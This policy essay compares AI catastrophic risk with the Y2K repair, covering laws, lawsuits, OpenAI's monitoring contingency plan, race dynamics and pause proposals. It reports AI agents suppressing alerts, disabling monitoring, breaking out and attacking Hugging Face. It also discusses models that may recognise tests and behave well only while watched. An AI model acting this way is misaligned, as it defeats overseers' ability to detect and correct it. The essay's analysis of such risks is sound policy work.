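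### Which programmes are legally binding?

| Programme | Binding? | Who enforces or checks it | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | European Commission | Up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
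| White House accord | No | Outside auditors | None in law |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. For a company with yearly sales of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

California and New York rely more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. A company's framework is therefore partly binding, because violating it can break the law, but the company may weaken it if it publishes the change. Illinois has passed a law on outside audits of developers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties, while its Preparedness Framework also covers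 practices beyond them.

President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. OpenAI has said its November agreements with evaluators help meet this commitment, so the accord may have had some effect even though no court can enforce it. Congress is considering a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*.

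On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the first state lawsuit over the 2026 incidents, bringing consumer protection and public nuisance claims against OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. He described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported.

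Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each incident as one violation, the total would be only $200,000, but it could count them differently. He also asks the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky, and to order monitoring and secure test environments. Such an order would matter more than the fine, because OpenAI could no longer relax those safeguards whenever it chose. The court has not yet ruled on his allegations.

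### What happens in an emergency?

OpenAI has a contingency plan for models that misbehave inside the company. Programs check a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine what the model has done. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the alert suggests a serious breach, the security, safety and research teams must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers.

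An agent could do a lot in that hour, and the plan works only if the alert arrives. Bonta's complaint cites an early October report by OpenAI that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. For Astra's public users, OpenAI added a system that stops suspicious activity without waiting for a person to respond.

In 2024 the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran two tabletop exercises with AI companies, in which participants talked through an imagined security incident and decided who would do what. In January 2025 it published a voluntary guide to sharing information during a real incident. The exercises covered attacks on AI systems and other computer security incidents, so they are less useful preparation for a biological attack or for an AI system that nobody can shut down.

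To respond to an incident, a government needs to hear about it quickly. CNA reported that AI companies have often disclosed their agents' break-outs weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. OpenAI introduced a new reporting process on 16 September, when it revealed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger, and New York will allow 72 hours.

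In September 2026 the United States also announced a channel with China to communicate about AI incidents. It could help either government avoid mistaking an AI system's unauthorised attack for a deliberate one. But an attack can spread within hours, and the US government could not explain one to China until the American company responsible had noticed it and reported it.

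## How far do the lessons of earlier repairs apply to catastrophic AI risk?

People now often compare AI risk to the Year 2000 error, as *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (Smith, 2026) does in its title. They draw opposite conclusions from the comparison. Some remember a disaster that engineers prevented and want to repeat that success, while others remember a scare that wasted money. Still others find the comparison too comforting, because engineers knew how to fix the date error but nobody knows how to control an AI system more capable than its overseers.

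### A success to copy

In the online forum post *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a programmer who works on software maintenance tools presented the repair as an example for AI safety to follow. "Alignment" means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The programmer had just watched Thomas's talk on the date error, and thought countries had cooperated far better on it than they did on Covid-19 in 2020.

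The post's explanations for the difference are mostly discouraging for AI. A repaired computer stayed repaired, whereas a virus produces new variants. The repair work also had an end date. An owner could set a computer's clock forward to see what would happen if they did nothing, which one reader of the post thought must have been decisive. Another reader pointed out that companies had about three years to budget for date repairs, while governments had about three weeks to decide on Covid measures, which people then had to keep up indefinitely.

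### Another false alarm?

In *AI Is Driving Many Crazy*, Briggs compared the fear of AI to Y2K "infected by covid". He complained that people never settle on how AI would do harm, and drop each reason once someone examines it. If an AI system became dangerous, he would unplug it, and he expects people to cope with the interruption as they do with other computer failures. But someone has to notice the danger first, and OpenAI has reported that agents inside the company were able to suppress alerts.

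Lawson (2026) is more careful in *The Day After 2*, which responds to an October report that AI companies were rehearsing for the day after a catastrophe and "racing to educate members of Congress". The companies expected the catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, within 6 to 12 months. Lawson traces such exercises to the research organisation RAND, whose 1996 study used a scenario in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks during a Middle East crisis. The United States is now at war with Iran, and he judges cyberattacks the least effective of Iran's responses so far. RAND has since applied its "Day After" method to advanced AI (Smith, Boudreaux et al., *Infinite Potential*).

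Lawson accepts that planning for emergencies is worthwhile, but he objects that companies use these stories to win the policies they want, and that journalists then treat the story, and the importance of the people worried by it, as evidence of the threat. He is right that rehearsing an attack does not make it more likely. Thirty years without a cyber catastrophe are also some evidence against the repeated predictions of one, though defenders spent heavily on security throughout that time.

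Other critics list predicted disasters that did not happen. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, cites the prediction after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* cites a 1964 forecast of an age of famine, and Townhall's *AI and the Same Old Politicized Hysteria* (2026) includes the 1968 warning of a "population bomb".

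How much a list of past false alarms proves depends on how large a risk people were warning about. Suppose the list contains 20 alarms. If each had carried a 5 percent chance of disaster, there would still have been a 36 percent chance that all 20 came to nothing. At 50 percent each, the chance would have been about one in a million. The list is therefore strong evidence against people who call disaster likely every time, but weak evidence against someone who puts the risk from AI at 5 percent. The critics who choose the entries also leave out warnings that were right, such as Molina and Rowland's about CFCs.

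### A harder problem

In November 2023, just after OpenAI had fired and rehired Sam Altman, the newspaper columnist Peggy Noonan expressed the third view in *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It’s Real*. She wrote that people should focus on AI "as if this is Y2K, only real".

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The statement warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, that nobody could easily predict how much this would speed up progress, and that the tools for slowing down still had to be developed, difficulties that did not arise in date repair.

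The table applies the six questions from the start to the date error and to the two main AI risks.

| Question | Year 2000 error | Misuse for hacking or biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the date known? | Yes | No, but ability tests give some warning | No, and it may never happen |
| Is there a repair? | Yes | Partial ones | None proven |
| Can engineers test it first? | Yes, by setting clocks forward | Partly, with staged attacks | Only on less capable systems |
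| Do those who pay benefit? | Mostly | Partly, since most benefits go to others | Partly, and they may lose ground to rivals |
| Does anyone outside check? | Auditors and regulators | Some testers, with limited access | Some testers, with limited access |
| Does waiting help? | Sometimes, as repairs got cheaper | Rarely, because attackers' tools improve too | Disputed |

The odds of an AI catastrophe are as uncertain as the date. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) describes two sets of forecasts. In 2023, nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5 percent chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. In a separate study, 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent. The two groups answered different questions, which explains some of the gap. The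 philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer, but she concludes from the disagreement that people are "clueless" about the risk.

News reports add to the confusion by giving different deadlines for similar estimates. Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026) quotes a senior Anthropic employee who put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10 percent "within the next decade". The Irish Times attributed a similar figure to a "whistleblower" at the company but gave the deadline as 2030.

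Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of an AI catastrophe. That doesn't justify treating them as zero. Someone who thought estimates of 0.4 percent and 30 percent were equally likely to be right would have to plan for a risk of about 15 percent, because the higher estimate accounts for almost all of the average.

The pace of change also matters, since slow change would let people repair problems as they appear. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that a new ability affects the world only after companies turn it into products and people adopt them, and that each stage can only happen so fast. Their argument is persuasive for hospitals and law firms, but less reassuring about an attacker, who needs no one else's approval to start using a new tool, or about AI that a developer uses inside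 its own laboratory.

### Repairs that do carry over

Some of the work on AI risk is close to ordinary remediation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost all the AI leaders its reporters asked in private named a deadly pathogen as the risk that worried them most. The column calls this plausible but not likely. Someone who wants to build a virus may need to order its DNA from a company, which can check orders against a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

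Inspectors can test this screening by placing disguised orders, much as engineers set clocks forward to test for date faults. Screening is useful whether an attacker learned the method from an AI system or a textbook, so the money is not wasted if fears about AI prove exaggerated. But unlike date faults, attackers adapt. They can split an order between several suppliers or find one that does not screen. Nearly every supplier therefore has to take part, and the screening has to continue indefinitely.

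Hardening software has the same strengths, but events in November 2026 suggest a drawback. Between 11 and 17 November, faults disrupted Microsoft's email, JPMorgan Chase's payments and some of Apple's services. WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reported that a failure in the US aviation regulator's network stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. According to UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026), social media posts had predicted a global cyberattack on 17 November that would empty bank accounts and shut down the internet for three months. People then mistook the real faults for this attack.

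The companies and the government said they had found no evidence of one. HeadTopics' *‘It’s not fine’* reported that Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, attributed the outages to organisations patching and upgrading old systems. Senator Mark Warner said that AI was finding flaws so quickly that organisations had to patch many of them at once, on systems that could not handle such rapid patching. If they are right, rushing to repair flaws found by AI caused some of the outages, much as a botched date repair caused a failure at an American spy satellite station in 2000. Microsoft's account partly supports theirs. The company blamed a defect in a network fix from the summer, together with extra traffic and reduced server capacity, but did not connect the fix with AI.

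### Overseeing a more capable system

No proven repair exists for an AI system that is more capable than its overseers. A weak chess player can check that a grandmaster's move is legal but can't tell whether it sets a trap ten moves later. Overseers would have the same trouble with a long program or research plan written by such a system. They could ask other AI systems to check it, but would then need to know whether those systems were reliable.

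AI systems are also harder to test. An office computer with its clock set forward behaved as it would on the real date, but a capable AI system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Researchers cannot find out directly whether a system would abuse the power to escape human control without giving it that power. Each new model also needs new tests, because a good result for one model may not hold for its successor.

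Critics reply that the danger is still imaginary. Townhall's *Bernie Sanders Is Set to Declare AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) argues that the "rogue AI" incidents of 2026 trace back largely to human choices. The date error also began with a human choice, since programmers chose to store years as two digits. Human causes are a good reason to hold the companies responsible, but somebody still has to find a repair.

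### Why delay pays more in a race

Suppose two AI developers are each deciding whether to pause to finish some safety work. Pausing costs a developer 5. Each developer that carries on adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost each of them 1,000, which adds 10 to each developer's expected losses. If only one pauses, the other takes business worth 20 from it. The table gives the expected result for one developer.

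| This developer's choice | If the other pauses | If the other carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | −5 | −5 − 10 − 20 = −35 |
| Carry on | −10 + 20 = 10 | −10 − 10 = −20 |

Each developer does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both lose 20 when they could have lost 5. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the laboratories' position in these terms. Random Lengths News' *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives".

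Both developers would pause if carrying on won no business from the other. Each would then lose 5 by pausing rather than 10 by carrying on if the other paused, and 15 rather than 20 if the other carried on. Most companies in 1999 were closer to this case. A bank that put off its date repairs saved some interest and perhaps some programmers' wages, but it did not overtake the banks that had started early, and it could not put off the work beyond New Year.

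A penalty of more than 15 for carrying on would make pausing the better choice for both AI developers. Before 2000, Visa was well placed to penalise banks because they needed its network. According to the forum post, Visa prepared to fine them up to £10,000 a month until their systems could handle the new dates. AI developers similarly depend on chips and data centres, but the suppliers earn more when development speeds up.

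The game also includes only the developers' own losses. A disaster would harm billions of people who have no part in the decision, so the pause is worth far more to the world than to either company.

### Do the warnings make things worse?

Warnings about advanced AI may have drawn people into the race to build it. A group that included Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015, partly out of fear of what the technology might do in the wrong hands, and former OpenAI staff with similar worries founded Anthropic in 2021. Both companies are now among the leading developers. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) describes executives' alarm as useful for lobbying and as "perversely excellent marketing", because a product that might end the world sounds worth investing in.

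Governments can react in the same way. A leader who hears that AI could end civilisation may conclude that it could also win a war, and want to get it first. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms* reported that President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" during a visit to Ireland in September 2026. It also reported that the panic led to little legislation because lawmakers feared losing ground to China.

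There is also evidence that warnings have encouraged restraint. After the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September with a warning about extinction, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that lawmakers, investors and the public had begun asking why companies were building the technology at all. Microsoft announced strict limits on its future models. Random Lengths News reported that share prices fell amid the warnings, which would be hard to explain if investors had taken them as advertising. Lawson's own history shows that even a fictional disaster can help. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, had helped change his views.

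Altman's case suggests that an actual failure can affect people more than a warning does. He had heard predictions of AI disaster for years, but he said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He then said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden".

Critics also point to the companies' conduct. Townhall's September column noted that Anthropic had built an automated, AI-controlled biology laboratory while warning of AI-made plagues, and that OpenAI was resisting legal liability. This is a reason to distrust the companies' promises, but it does not show that they disbelieve their own warnings, because in the game above even a developer that fully believes in the danger has a reason to continue.

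Nobody has measured the overall effect of warnings. In the earlier formula, they raise the original danger when they attract money and rivals, and increase the repair when they prompt safeguards. The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic is the best evidence that warnings attract rivals, but Google and others were already investing in AI, so a race would probably have happened anyway. Now that the race is well under way, another general warning can attract few new rivals, while a specific one, such as a list of flaws a model has found, still gives defenders something to repair.

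### Attempts to buy time

"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in case a slowdown becomes necessary. Willison (2026) reported that 1,324 people had signed it within a week, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

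The request is for tools to detect a developer that carries on training. This is roughly what the two-developer game lacks, and a penalty can't work without it. Inspectors might, for instance, monitor how much computing power each data centre uses for training. But signing the statement requires little sacrifice from the companies, and they can keep training models until the tools exist.

Amodei argued in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions move too slowly for AI. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace of development, and that governments cooperate. Altman and Musk supported the call to slow down. Anthropic could adopt only the first of these three measures on its own, and outside evaluators alone cannot stop a competitor from gaining ground.

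How much time a slowdown adds for safety research depends on what happens during it. Suppose a dangerous system is three years away and the safety research will take four. A one-year pause is long enough if the research continues at full speed. If the research runs at half speed during the pause because researchers need newer models to study, the pause must last two years. If only the leading company pauses and its nearest competitor is six months behind, the pause delays the dangerous system by about six months.

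Improve the News' *Anthropic Urges AI Labs to Pause Frontier Development* (2026) summarises the objection that a pause makes AI more dangerous, because people learn to defend against misuse by working with real systems. This is a good argument against banning research on existing models, but researchers could keep studying those models while developers stopped training more capable ones.

Competition with China is the more serious difficulty. In *America couldn’t govern AI if it wanted to*, Laffin (2026) thinks the realistic course is to "beat China and pray that catastrophes are small". Winning would help if the main danger were what China might do with advanced AI, but not if it were losing control of the system, since an American system could escape its developers as easily as a Chinese one.

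Townhall's September column dismisses an AI treaty by listing international agreements that failed, from the League of Nations to the Paris climate accord. The list leaves out the Montreal Protocol, which every country ratified. But the ban on CFCs was easier to enforce than an AI treaty would be, because scientists could detect secret production by sampling the air. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that AI needs none of the rare materials that make nuclear weapons hard to build, and that models spread easily once someone releases them. He suspects that treaties would be too slow.

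Some politicians want to go much further than the July statement. Senator Bernie Sanders planned to use a speech on 2 December to demand an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Townhall objected that this would risk a real recession to avoid a hypothetical disaster, and that "uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence of catastrophe". The objection about cost is much weaker against "Pacing the Frontier", because the tools it asks for, like a contingency plan, would cost little unless somebody had to use them.

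### Telling a prevented disaster from a false alarm

If no AI catastrophe happens, both sides will claim to have been right. A security director in TechRadar's *AI and the ghosts of tech booms past* expects the preparedness paradox to discredit accurate warnings about AI, but people whose warnings were false could also cite it. The best evidence of who was right would come from places where nobody made the repair, as with the date error.

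For misuse, this means watching models that developers release with weak safeguards. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such models are dangerous, in the sense that they carry a 20 percent chance of a mass-casualty attack each year. Three years without an attack would lower that belief from 50 percent to 34 percent. If the claimed danger were 2 percent a year, the same three years would lower it only to 48 percent. A decade without an attack could therefore be strong evidence against the most alarming forecasts but barely weaken the moderate ones.

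Attempts that defenders stopped would be more informative. If DNA suppliers regularly caught customers who had used AI to design a pathogen, that would be good evidence that screening had prevented attacks. If suppliers tested their screening thoroughly and still caught nobody, the fear of such attacks would look exaggerated.

Forecasters could also make their warnings easier to check. In March 2026 Anthropic privately warned officials that its Mythos model made large cyberattacks "much more likely in 2026", as an earlier Axios *Behind the Curtain* column (2026) reported. The warning had a date but gave no probability and did not define a large attack. Anthropic then restricted access to the model, which may have changed the outcome. The forecast that Lawson criticised is more specific about the attack. It will have failed if no attack shuts down banking, the internet, power or water by October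 2027, unless defenders can show that they stopped one.

A claim about what AI can do is easier to test than a claim about what will happen, because precautions do not make a claim about capability false. The Irish Times reported Amodei's warning that within a year a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet". Researchers could test a smaller version of that claim on an isolated copy of a network, even if every company kept its agents under control.

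Loss of control needs a different comparison. Researchers could train similar models with and without a safety method, give both the same opportunities to deceive their overseers in a sealed environment, and repeat the experiment as models improve. If the models trained without the method misbehaved less as they became more capable, there would be less reason for alarm. If they misbehaved more and the models trained with it did not, the method would have prevented real misbehaviour, at least at the capability levels tested. The results would still depend on the models not recognising the experiment.

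Makrehchi suggests watching for broader signs, including whether AI systems begin to improve their own training without human oversight, and whether audits and incident reports reduce harm or harm grows faster than people can oversee it. Judging the second sign requires a count that includes incidents companies would rather not report. Otherwise, a fall in the count could mean either that safeguards were working or that fewer people were reporting incidents.
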